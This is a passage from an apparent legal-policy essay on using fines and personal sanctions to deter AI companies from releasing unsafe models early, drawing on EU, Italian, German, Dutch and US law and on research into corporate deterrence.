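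Coffee thought that most corporate crime began at lower and middle levels of management. More senior people probably decide whether to release a major AI model. But chief executives can still behave like Coffee's middle managers if their pay depends on this year's results and they expect to leave before any investigation ends.

### Harm that exceeds the company's assets

A company can't lose more than it has, so the fine needed to deter a crime may be more than it can pay. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap". If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter it. The company couldn't pay that much, so writing the fine into law would add no deterrence. Coffee says a $5 million fine is no more threatening than a $500,000 fine to a small company that can afford neither.

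The trap could be serious for AI because the possible harm is so large. Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion, and the early release adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that causes $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, well above the $2 billion gain, so the release is a net loss for society. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, however much a court orders it to pay in damages or fines for the catastrophe. Its expected loss is therefore $1 billion, and the release still looks profitable.

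In practice, the limit on a fine is probably lower than the company's full value. Coffee argues that judges avoid crushing fines because they hurt shareholders, creditors, workers who lose their jobs and sometimes customers who pay higher prices. In the major American price-fixing case of the 1950s against makers of electrical equipment, the average fine on a company was $16,550.

A personal sanction might help here, because an executive can fear prison even when the company has nothing left to lose. But if the state acts only after a catastrophe, the executive faces at most a 1% chance of prison. Polinsky and Shavell prefer to punish employees only if they failed to meet a standard of care. In theory, employees then meet the standard and nobody goes to prison. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that courts make mistakes, and that frightened employees may become too cautious or avoid worthwhile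 work.

The state can also avoid much of the problem by punishing the breach before any harm occurs, which Article 101 allows because it requires only an infringement. If the Commission caught half of all releases with unfinished assessments, a fine of $4 billion would cancel the $2 billion gain, and a company worth $100 billion could pay it. The company's limited assets matter most when the authority learns of a breach only because of a disaster, or when it catches very few breaches.

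### Fines that discourage a company from looking

Arlen and Kraakman describe a case in which a larger fine is worse than useless. Companies that monitor their staff prevent some misconduct, but they also produce evidence of the misconduct they don't prevent. If they must pay for every breach that comes to light, this evidence costs them money.

In their example, five employees break the rules if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each breach, so the company can expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company can expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring. A larger fine widens the gap, because monitoring adds half a fine to what the company can expect to pay.

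The result depends on how much misconduct the monitoring prevents. If monitoring had cut the number of offenders from five to one, the company could have expected to pay only half a fine on average, and might have chosen to monitor. Hamdani and Klement later argued that harsh penalties on the whole business might also discourage monitoring in professional firms, such as accountancy partnerships.

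An AI developer faces a similar choice about how thoroughly to test its models. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability in time to fix it, but they also create a record of what the company knew. In the hospital example, the chief risk officer's unanswered memo was such a record, and it made the fine larger.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the fine depend on whether the company monitored properly. Suppose the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, and a company that monitors properly pays nothing for the breaches it finds. The company in the example then expects to pay one fine if it doesn't monitor, but only the cost of monitoring, half as much, if it does. For most purposes, they prefer a compromise in which companies that monitor and report their own breaches still pay, but much less than those that don't.

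The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to define proper monitoring, which is hard for tests of AI models because the methods change with the models. Arlen and Kraakman reply that even a badly defined duty produces some monitoring, while automatic liability for every breach may produce none.

Article 101 allows a lower fine for a company that finds and reports its own breach, but does not promise one. If lawmakers raised the maximum fine from 3% of turnover to 20% without that promise, they would make early release less profitable but also give companies more reason not to look for their own breaches. Personal sanctions could have the same drawback, because an executive who fears prison for a known risk may prefer not to know about it.

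### Evidence on corporate penalties

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence on how well legal penalties work in practice. They did this systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration and described it as the first of its kind on corporate crime. They searched 41 databases and other sources up to the summer of 2012 and found 265 eligible studies.

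Simpson and colleagues accepted almost any quantitative design, including experiments, comparisons of offending before and after a change, and studies that looked for correlations in official records. The outcome could be actual offending or what people said they would do in a hypothetical situation. They sorted the results by the type of intervention, whether the study concerned individuals, companies or geographic areas, and whether it followed them over time. They then calculated an average effect for each group that had enough data.

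Punitive sanctions had no consistent deterrent effect. The average correlation was 0.083 across ten company-level results, where a positive number means less offending (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18), and 0.029 across eleven results for individuals (−0.08 to 0.14). Two company-level results from studies that followed offending over time averaged −0.053, which means slightly more offending, but this was not statistically significant either.

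Combinations of different interventions did better, with statistically significant average correlations of 0.114 for companies (0.01 to 0.22) and 0.096 for individuals. Both are still small, since a correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The findings on regulatory policy, which includes inspections, were contradictory. Eight company-level comparisons between groups showed a large deterrent effect of 0.87 standard deviations, while eighteen correlations averaged −0.061, which was not significant. Altogether, 16 of the 25 average effects pointed towards deterrence, but only four were significant.

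This evidence is too weak to show that corporate fines don't work. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten results, and most of the studies could not rule out other explanations. For example, authorities may punish the worst offenders most, which would make punishment look ineffective. Simpson and colleagues also note that fines are often smaller than the harm. If they are also smaller than the gain, Becker's condition implies that they will fail, so weak results for small fines don't show what a fine of 10% of turnover would do.

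The review's evidence does not favour personal sanctions either. The results for individuals were as weak as those for companies, and the category of punitive sanctions was too broad to separate the effect of fining a company from that of penalising its managers. The positive findings may also be unreliable, since less rigorous studies and older ones tended to show stronger deterrence.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a later meta-analysis that shares at least one author with the Campbell review, used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single intervention that significantly deterred companies, and its effect was less consistent than that of combined interventions, which deterred them consistently. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay, calls these findings credible within the considerable limits of the data and stresses inspections backed by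 a range of penalties and remedies.

This evidence offers modest support for regulators putting more effort into inspections and combining several tools. More inspections would raise the chance of a fine, but they would not be enough in the $2 billion example without a higher maximum fine or some other loss, because the company profits even when it is sure to be caught.

### Can shareholders and markets do the job?

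Defenders of company-only penalties can reasonably reply that the fine is only part of what a company loses. Customers may leave, lenders may charge more and the share price may fall. If these losses total R, the condition becomes p × (F + R) ≥ G. If a $600 million fine is certain to be imposed, another $1.4 billion in losses would cancel the gain from early release. That is 7% of the company's turnover, which is conceivable after a major scandal.

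Arlen and Kraakman accept that markets sometimes make a company bear the full cost of its misconduct. They still see a use for corporate liability in those cases, because it convinces employees that the company will carry out its threats to investigate and punish them.

How much customers punish a company probably depends on whom it hurt. A company that cheats its customers can expect to lose some of them. But the hospital group in the earlier example may not have been the developer's customer. Businesses that use the model to find flaws in their own software were not harmed and may be glad to have had it early.

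Shareholders can discipline a salaried manager more precisely than a regulator can. They can press the board to delay bonuses for several years, or to pay them only if no breach comes to light. Paying the manager in shares is less effective. If a $3 billion fine leaves a company worth $100 billion with a net loss of $1 billion, its shares fall by about 1%. A manager who holds $2 million of them loses about $20,000, compared with $2 million if the company takes back a bonus of that size.

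Shareholders may not want to discipline anyone. In the original example they are $1.4 billion better off after the fine, so they have no financial reason to dismiss the executives who arranged the release. They may also be unable to remove a founder who controls most of the votes. Shareholder pressure therefore works best when the breach has left the company worse off, and a low ceiling on fines makes that less likely.

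Restricting sales could make the breach less profitable. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose a quarter of the $2 billion gain comes from the European Union. If the Commission had the model withdrawn there on the day of release, the company would lose $500 million. After a $600 million fine, it would still be $900 million ahead. The withdrawal and the fine together would cancel the gain only if the Union accounted for at least 70% of it.

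A withdrawal months later would remove less of the gain. But if the company tied the salaried manager's bonus to a full year of European sales instead of the release date, the withdrawal could still affect the manager in a way the corporate fine does not.

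## Can European law already punish individuals for an AI company's failures?

The AI Act has no penalty aimed at AI company executives, but it allows national law to add one. Some countries can already punish managers for offences their companies commit, and since 30 September 2026 Italy can imprison people for neglecting the safety of high-risk AI systems.

### Article 99 and the EUR 35 million fine

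Some press coverage has claimed that the AI Act exposes executives to fines of up to EUR 35 million. The figure comes from Article 99, which caps the fines that national authorities impose over AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. (Article 101 covers general-purpose models.) Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a law firm's guide to the penalties, lists the caps as EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices such as social scoring, EUR 15 million or 3% for breaching the duties on AI systems, and EUR 7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The higher of the two figures normally applies.

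These fines fall on "operators", the businesses that make, import, distribute or professionally use an AI system. An executive who orders a release acts for the company, which remains the provider.

The EU AI Act defines both a provider and a deployer (a professional user) as a natural or legal person. A self-employed programmer who sells recruitment software under her own name is therefore a provider and can be fined personally under Article 99. For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99 caps each fine at a fixed amount, which is EUR 35 million for a prohibited practice, or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. If her turnover is EUR 200,000, the most she could pay is EUR 14,000 for a prohibited practice and EUR 6,000 for breaching an ordinary duty.

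A court might be able to treat an executive as an operator under the AI Act, alongside the company. In a similar case under the GDPR in 2021, a German appeal court in Dresden held a managing director liable for damages as a data controller in his own right. This argument would be harder to make against a provider's executives, because the AI Act only counts someone as a provider if they market the system under their own name or trademark. The definition of a deployer is looser, so the argument might have a better chance against a deployer's executives.

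Article 99 also requires each country to set its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive and may include non-monetary measures. It neither requires nor forbids penalties for directors. EU law is sometimes more demanding, as with the temporary bans from management roles in the NIS2 cybersecurity directive.

Freshfields notes that national penalties must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence. It probably doesn't stop a country from fining a company and prosecuting its manager. In *Orsi and Baldetti* (2017), Italian authorities had imposed tax penalties on two companies for unpaid VAT and then prosecuted the people who ran them. The European Court of Justice held that the rule applies only when the same person faces punishment twice, and that a company and its manager are different persons.

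### Italy's Article 437-bis

Italy's parliament passed a general AI law in September 2025 that required the government to create new criminal offences. According to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI*, the offences had to cover people who fail to adopt safety measures for AI systems and so create a concrete danger. The liability rules also had to reflect how much control the accused actually had over the system.

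The Italian government added Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code through Legislative Decree 160/2026. Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia*, a newspaper analysis, calls it the first general criminal provision on the safety of high-risk AI systems. "High-risk" is the AI Act's category for systems with sensitive uses, which is separate from the systemic risk of the most capable models. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of a system that controls traffic lights. A system that only analyses traffic flows is not high-risk.

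The main offence applies to anyone who fails to adopt the measures required when designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk system. These include technical measures to prevent malfunctions or tampering, and human oversight, so that someone can notice a fault and stop the system. The failure must endanger life or safety, but nobody has to be hurt. Suppose an engineering manager knowingly leaves out the check that stops a traffic-light system from showing green in every direction, and this then happens at a busy junction. The manager can be guilty even if every driver brakes in time.

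A second offence covers people who tamper with a high-risk system. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the prison terms in the final decree, and Mondaq, in a separate note on the decree, gives the reduction for gross negligence as between one-sixth and one-third. Applying that reduction to the ordinary terms gives the middle row of this table:

| Conduct | Danger to life or to public or individual safety | Danger to State security |
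|---|---|---|
| Intentionally omitting safeguards or oversight | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Omitting them through gross negligence | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Tampering with a system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The final decree punishes danger to the public less severely than the draft did. The draft set a penalty of two to eight years for an intentional omission that endangered public safety, according to the legal analysis *Intelligenza artificiale* (Rinaldini, 2026). The adopted decree groups public safety with individual safety, so the maximum is five years whether the omission endangers one person or many, unless it also threatens the State.

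#### Intent and gross negligence

All of these offences require more than ordinary carelessness. Tampering must be intentional. For a missing safeguard, a prosecutor must prove intent or gross negligence, meaning a particularly serious lack of care, prudence or skill.

Rinaldini explains that the government took the gross-negligence threshold from Italy's rules on medical liability. She defends the choice by arguing that AI changes quickly and that even a diligent developer can't foresee everything a complex system will do. If every technical error could be a crime, developers would in effect be liable without fault, and the most cautious ones might leave the market. But she worries that courts could interpret gross negligence so broadly that they recreate this problem.

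The threshold should help reduce the excessive caution that Polinsky and Shavell feared personal penalties would cause. A developer who runs reasonable tests but misses a rare fault should avoid punishment, while one who never tests the emergency stop is more likely to face it. It is less clear how a court would treat someone who chose a recognised testing method that other experts already considered out of date.

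Professional users face a more lenient rule. The draft included them in the main offence, but under the final text they are liable only if they intentionally omit human oversight. A hospital manager who forgets to schedule anyone to supervise a high-risk diagnostic system does not commit this offence, however careless the mistake. The manager could still face older charges, such as negligent injury, if a patient were harmed.

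The word "anyone" leaves open who at a developer would stand trial. Criminal responsibility in Italy is personal, so a chief executive would not be guilty merely for being in charge. The prosecutor would have to show that the accused should have ensured the safeguard was in place and could have done so. A written assignment of responsibility would be useful evidence of both. It could also protect the other executives, so they have a reason to want one.

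#### How the company becomes liable

The individual's offence can make the company liable under Legislative Decree 231/2001, Italy's general law on corporate liability for crime. The offender must be a senior figure or someone under a senior figure's supervision, and must have acted in the company's interest or to its advantage. Italian courts have counted the money or time a company saves by skipping safety measures as an advantage. Releasing a system early to meet a deadline could therefore count too.

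The fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas". Under the 2001 decree, a court sets the value of a quota between about EUR 258 and EUR 1,549 according to the company's finances, so the fine runs from about EUR 155,000 to EUR 1.55 million. Even the maximum is under 0.02% of a EUR 10 billion turnover. The other sanctions might hurt a company of that size more. According to Mondaq, they include the suspension or loss of licences connected to the offence, exclusion from public contracts and subsidies, and a ban on advertising. The government did not include a complete ban on carrying on the business, which Rinaldini attributes to the principle of proportionality.

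A company can avoid liability under the 2001 decree if it had already adopted and effectively implemented a suitable programme to prevent offences of that kind. This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's proposal to fine companies less if they monitor properly. If a senior person committed the offence, the company must also show, among other things, that the person fraudulently evaded the programme, which is hard to do when the chief executive openly approved the release.

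Rinaldini points out that the company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender. She expects this to matter for AI, where the people who develop, supply, configure and supervise a system may all have contributed to a failure. The rule is close to the one in *Deutsche Wohnen*, although someone must still have committed the offence. It has the same drawback, since a prosecutor with limited time may pursue only the company.

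#### Which AI failures the offence covers

Article 437-bis applies only where a system is high-risk and the failure endangers life, safety or the State. Software that ranks job applicants is usually high-risk under the AI Act, but a flaw in it will rarely endanger anyone. The offence is more likely to matter for medical devices, transport and critical infrastructure.

The Italian offence does not apply to most of the models that the Code of Practice covers. A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system merely because it is very capable. The model in the earlier hospital example was a general tool for finding software flaws, which is probably not a high-risk system, so the offence would not apply.

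It might apply if a medical company built the same model into a high-risk device. The device maker's managers would be the obvious suspects. The model developer's staff would be harder to prosecute, because they trained a general model and may not have known about the device. A prosecutor would have a better case against them if they had trained a special version for the device.

Another difficulty is that the Italian offence punishes people who omit required safeguards, but the AI Act does not yet require most of them. According to Mondaq, an EU amending regulation has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

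A defendant could therefore argue that nobody can omit a measure before the law requires it. The prosecution could reply that other rules, such as those on medical devices or machinery, already required the measure. Rinaldini describes the AI Act's duties as a relevant standard for judging a company's safeguards, but not necessarily the only one. Still, criminal courts must interpret offences strictly, and the defence seems strong where no other law covers the system. Until the postponed rules apply, tampering is easier to prosecute because it does not depend on a missing safeguard, though the defendant could still dispute whether a system can already count as high-risk.

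### German and Dutch rules on managers

Germany and the Netherlands have general rules that can hold managers responsible for a company's breach. These rules can apply without an AI-specific crime, but only if the country's own authorities or courts can punish the breach.

In Germany, sections 9, 30 and 130 of the Administrative Offences Act work together. Suppose a German company uses recruitment software without the legally required human oversight, at a time when the relevant duties already apply and German law provides a fine for breaching them. The company bears the duty as deployer, so at first sight its head of personnel has breached nothing.

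Section 9 closes this gap. It lets an authority treat the company's duty as if it also belonged to the company's legal representatives, and to people whom the company has put in charge of all or part of the business or has expressly told to perform one of its duties on their own responsibility. If the head of personnel is one of these people, the authority can fine them for the missing oversight. Because an express assignment of responsibility can create personal liability where there was none before, a vague job description is safer for the manager, but it also makes it harder to find out who was in charge.

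Section 130 applies to more senior people. It punishes the owner of a business who intentionally or negligently fails to supervise it, if proper supervision would have prevented a breach or made it much harder. The owner is usually the company, so section 9 again transfers the duty to its directors. A director who gave the recruitment software to an untrained manager and never checked on them could be fined even if the director didn't know about the particular breach. The maximum fine is EUR 1 million if the breach is a crime, or the maximum for the breach itself if it is only an administrative offence.

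Section 30, by contrast, lets an authority fine the company for what its managers did, including failing to supervise. After *Deutsche Wohnen*, authorities no longer need this step under the GDPR, so they have less reason to use sections 9 and 130, which remain in force.

If Germany applies these sections to Article 99, the EUR 35 million claim could become partly true. A manager held responsible for the company's offence could in principle be fined up to the maximum in euros for that offence. This liability would come from German law, and any fine would have to be proportionate to the manager's means and fault.

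The Dutch rule depends more on what the manager knew. Article 51 of the Dutch Criminal Code lets the state punish people who ordered a company's offence or in fact directed the prohibited act, and the General Administrative Law Act extends this to administrative fines. The authority must first establish that the company committed the offence and then show that the individual directed the conduct. The individual does not need to sit on the board.

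Under the case law of the Dutch Supreme Court, a person can count as directing conduct if they had the power and a reasonable duty to prevent it, took no steps to do so, and knowingly accepted a considerable chance that it would happen. A chief executive who reads a warning that the company is breaking the law and lets the work continue could meet this test. A chief executive who should have asked but never did has a better defence here than under section 130, which punishes negligent supervision.

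In the hospital example, a Dutch authority probably couldn't use the chief risk officer's memo, even though it would be good evidence under the Dutch test because it shows that the head of product knew of the weakness before the release. As Freshfields explains, only the European Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it fines providers directly under EU law. A national authority that can't punish the company for breaching those duties has no offence to attribute to the manager. The same problem probably arises under the German rules.

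So these rules are least useful for the models with the greatest potential for harm, unless the same conduct also breaks another law, which it often might. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, noted in May 2026 that most enforcement against AI in Europe still relied on data protection, consumer and competition law.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition to police forces and other public bodies. It built a database of more than 30 billion photographs by collecting pictures from the internet without asking the people in them. A customer uploads a photograph of someone, and the software looks for other pictures of the same face.

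In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a EUR 30.5 million fine on Clearview for breaching the GDPR. It also ordered the company to stop the violations and threatened further penalties of up to EUR 5.1 million if the company did not comply. France, Italy and Greece had already fined Clearview EUR 20 million each, but those fines had not ended its practices.

The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would now investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In terms almost identical to the Dutch test, he said directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, and thereby consciously accept it.

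The case that a director knew of the legal risk looks strong once several regulators have decided that European privacy law applies to an American company with no European office. Before those decisions, a director might have believed that it did not. Repeated fines can therefore make a later case against a company's directors easier, even if the company never pays. The authority would still have to show who had the power to stop the data collection, but in a small company that is usually clear.

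Collecting the money is harder. Clearview called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, and said it had no place of business in the Netherlands or the European Union. Its directors could respond the same way to a personal fine. Collecting a fine from a director who lives and keeps their money in the United States depends on American courts or authorities, which have no general duty to collect it.

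Criminal proceedings could be more of a threat, because an accused person may have to avoid travelling to Europe. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Some intentional data protection violations are crimes under Austrian law, punishable by up to one year in prison. A complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, and they must still prove that each person they charge acted intentionally.

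The Clearview case suggests what would happen with other AI companies outside Europe, but a large developer with European offices, customers and bank accounts can't ignore a corporate fine as Clearview did. Its executives may also need to visit those offices, which would make a personal case against them easier to enforce. The Dutch authority turned to Clearview's directors in a case where the corporate fine was least effective, though being outside Europe protects the directors too.

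### Can the company recover its fine from the manager?

Even if the law punishes only the company, the company may be able to recover the fine from the responsible director. Under German company law, directors who breach their duties must compensate the company for the loss. Breaking the law is normally a breach of duty, so a fine looks like a loss that the director should repay.

In a case about a steel cartel, the German Federal Court of Justice considered whether a company can recover its fine from a director. The managing director of a steel company had taken part in illegal exchanges between competitors for more than a decade. The German competition authority fined the company EUR 4.1 million and the director EUR 126,000. The company sued him for the EUR 4.1 million, and a related company claimed about EUR 1 million for legal fees and other costs. The lower courts rejected the claim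 for the fine.

In February 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice whether EU competition law prevents such a claim. Germany must ensure that cartel fines on companies are effective and dissuasive, and the court doubted whether they would be if a company could recover the fine from someone else.

The case against recovery is that the authority chose a fine that would hurt a company of that size and had already fined the director separately. German law caps the personal fine for a cartel at EUR 1 million, while the company can owe up to 10% of its turnover. If the company could recover its fine by suing the director, the director would owe far more than the limit parliament had set for individuals. An English court took a similar view in *Safeway v Twigger* (2010). It refused to let a supermarket chain recover a competition penalty from its former directors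 and employees, holding that the penalty was for the company's own breach.

Supporters of letting companies recover fines from directors reply that a fine has served its purpose once the authority has collected it. The company still bears the risk that the director can't repay, and it usually bears most of the cost. Unlike a fine on the company, the threat of a claim also gives directors a personal reason to obey the law. If the company can't sue, its shareholders pay for a breach that the director committed and perhaps profited from through a bonus.

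Insurance complicates both arguments, because many companies buy liability insurance for their directors. Suppose the developer in the hospital example pays a fine of EUR 150 million and sues a director who owns EUR 3 million. Without insurance, it can recover at most 2% of the fine, so the fine keeps nearly all its effect on the company. If a policy covers EUR 50 million, the company recovers about a third of the fine, nearly all of it from the insurer. Recovery then weakens the penalty on the company and may cost the director little.

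German law limits this a little. If a stock corporation insures its management board, each member must bear at least 10% of any loss, up to a ceiling of no less than one and a half times their fixed yearly pay. A director with a fixed salary of EUR 1 million could therefore have to bear EUR 1.5 million. But directors may buy their own insurance for that share. Insurers commonly refuse to pay for knowing breaches, though, and a memo like the chief risk officer's would give them good grounds to refuse.

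The arguments against letting a company recover a fine from its directors could also apply to AI, because Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act require dissuasive penalties too, but they may be weaker for AI fines. German cartel law already provides a separate fine for individuals, so a recovery lawsuit adds a second penalty. Article 101 has no fine for individuals, so a claim by the company may be the only way to make a director bear the cost of the company's fine. If EU law also bars recovery of AI fines, the company will have to rely on dismissal and lost pay to penalize directors.

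Even where the law permits recovery, it works better against directors than against the people likely to own the risk under the Code of Practice. A head of research or product may be an ordinary employee, and German labour courts protect employees from much of the cost of their mistakes at work. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence and usually only a share for ordinary negligence. Even for gross negligence, a court may reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the employee's salary.

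## What could American law do to AI executives, now and under the 2026 bills?

In the United States, a food or drug executive can be guilty of a crime without knowing anything was wrong, whereas Italian prosecutors must prove at least gross negligence before an engineer can go to prison for a missing safeguard. The American rule doesn't apply to most AI companies, and Congress has not yet created an equivalent for them. Two bills from autumn 2026 would allow prison sentences for people at these companies, but they differ widely in what a prosecutor would have to prove.

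### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded food or drugs between states, regardless of what the shipper knew or intended. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over faulty shipments. The jury convicted Dotterweich but couldn't agree on a verdict for the company.

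In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. It held that everyone with "a responsible share" in the prohibited shipment commits the offence. It declined to define such a share, trusting prosecutors, judges and juries to be sensible. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly assign it to someone who meant no wrong.

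*United States v. Park* (1975) extended the doctrine to the head of a very large company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about them. Two months later, they found rodents there again. Park said he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three.

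Under *Park*, a prosecutor has to show that a violation occurred, that the executive's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the executive knew about the violation. The executive can argue in defense that they were powerless to prevent it.

Under a rule like this, a written assignment of responsibility would be central to the case. If the rule covered the hospital example, in which a developer released a model over its chief risk officer's objection, the head of product could not escape liability by saying they never read the memo, because they owned the risk and had the authority to act. The chief risk officer, who had no veto, could plausibly claim to have been powerless.

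The penalty for a first offence without intent to defraud is at most a year in prison, and judges have rarely imposed it. One exception was Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company behind a national salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each was sentenced to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. But the court thought they knew or should have known that their farms were unsanitary, so the case doesn't show that judges would jail a blameless executive.

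The 1938 act also covers medical devices, which include some diagnostic software. An executive who sells a misbranded AI diagnostic tool could therefore face prosecution under *Park* today. But no federal law makes it a crime to release a general-purpose model without adequate safeguards. Congress could pass such a law and specify whom prosecutors can charge. The Clean Water Act, for example, expressly lets them charge "any responsible corporate officer", although its main offences require at least negligence.

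### Oversight duties in Delaware

Shareholders can also try to hold executives responsible. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe the company a duty to oversee its compliance with the law.

The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he accepted that directors could be liable for a sustained failure of oversight. He also called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

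Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that shareholders must prove more than carelessness to win. They must show either that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or that the directors had such a system and consciously ignored its reports.

The duty has some force where a board never discusses its company's main danger. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let their case proceed. Directors of an AI developer might be similarly exposed if their board never discussed severe risks. They would have a much better defence if it had the oversight committee described in Measure 8.1 of the European Code of Practice, so Delaware law gives them a modest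 personal reason to set one up.

In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for problems and report them upwards, usually within their own area. By that reasoning, a head of research who conceals evidence that a model is breaking the law could be liable. But a few weeks later the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. It also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, because the shareholders had no good reason to bypass the board.

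That outcome shows why these suits rarely succeed. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must usually show that the board can't decide impartially whether to sue. They need specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question witnesses. Courts also distinguish between ignoring illegal conduct and taking a bad business risk. If a board reads the chief risk officer's memo, discusses it and lawfully releases the model anyway, it has probably not breached this duty, even if the decision turns out terribly.

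Even a successful claim may cost directors little. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors settled a suit over their oversight of the plane for $237.5 million in 2021. Insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

### Drizly and the chief executive's next company

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a milder tool that is harder for an executive to escape by changing jobs. A 2020 breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The FTC alleged that the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about security problems for two years without fixing them.

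The order, which the FTC finalised in January 2023, binds Rellas personally. For ten years, if he becomes the majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer with security duties at another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has an information security programme. He paid no fine and can work wherever he likes, but he could face civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

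A similar order could require the head of an AI company to maintain independent testing at any later company that trains powerful models. This would suit the AI industry, where founders and researchers often move between firms. It would do less to deter the first breach, because its main effect on the executive would be a requirement not to neglect safety again.

Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the order against Drizly but objected to naming Rellas. She argued that a chief executive must choose among many priorities, and that the agency was substituting its judgement for the company's. Her objection is reasonable for a first security lapse, but weaker when an executive has already received a specific warning.

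States can use consumer protection law against executives too. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a suit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. The complaint alone doesn't prove Florida's claims or establish that Altman is personally liable.

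### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as browsing websites and running code. The bill would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Dickinson Wright explains that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything.

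The bill has separate tests for the operator, who runs an agent, and the developer, who builds it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes them as follows:

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Fails to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| State of mind | Knowingly runs the agent, which "recklessly" causes the harm | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
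| Liability | Provisions of the federal hacking law apply | Criminal and civil |

The word "recklessly" is awkward here because software can't be reckless in the usual criminal-law sense, which means knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. A court would probably ask whether the operator was reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* supports this reading, quoting Hawley as writing that the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way."

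The developer's test is easier for prosecutors to meet. A developer can have "reason to know" of a capability it never noticed, if a sensible developer would have noticed it. This is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a crime that could lead to prison. Hawley has described a test that is harder to meet, under which prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. A developer that did no testing might escape liability under his test but not under "reason to know", so his version could reward ignorance.

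Murphy's claim that the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time" probably goes further than the tests do. As MeriTalk reports them, neither test makes executives liable simply because they run the company. Under general federal law, a prosecutor could still charge an executive who personally committed the offence, or who knowingly helped or caused the company to commit it. The prosecutor might also try to use *Park*, but courts have mostly limited that doctrine to public-welfare laws, and they are reluctant to drop the requirement to prove a guilty mind where the penalties are severe.

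The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue operators and developers to stop hacking offences. They would not need a conviction first, so they might use this power more often than the criminal provisions.

### An agent that hacks without its developer's knowledge

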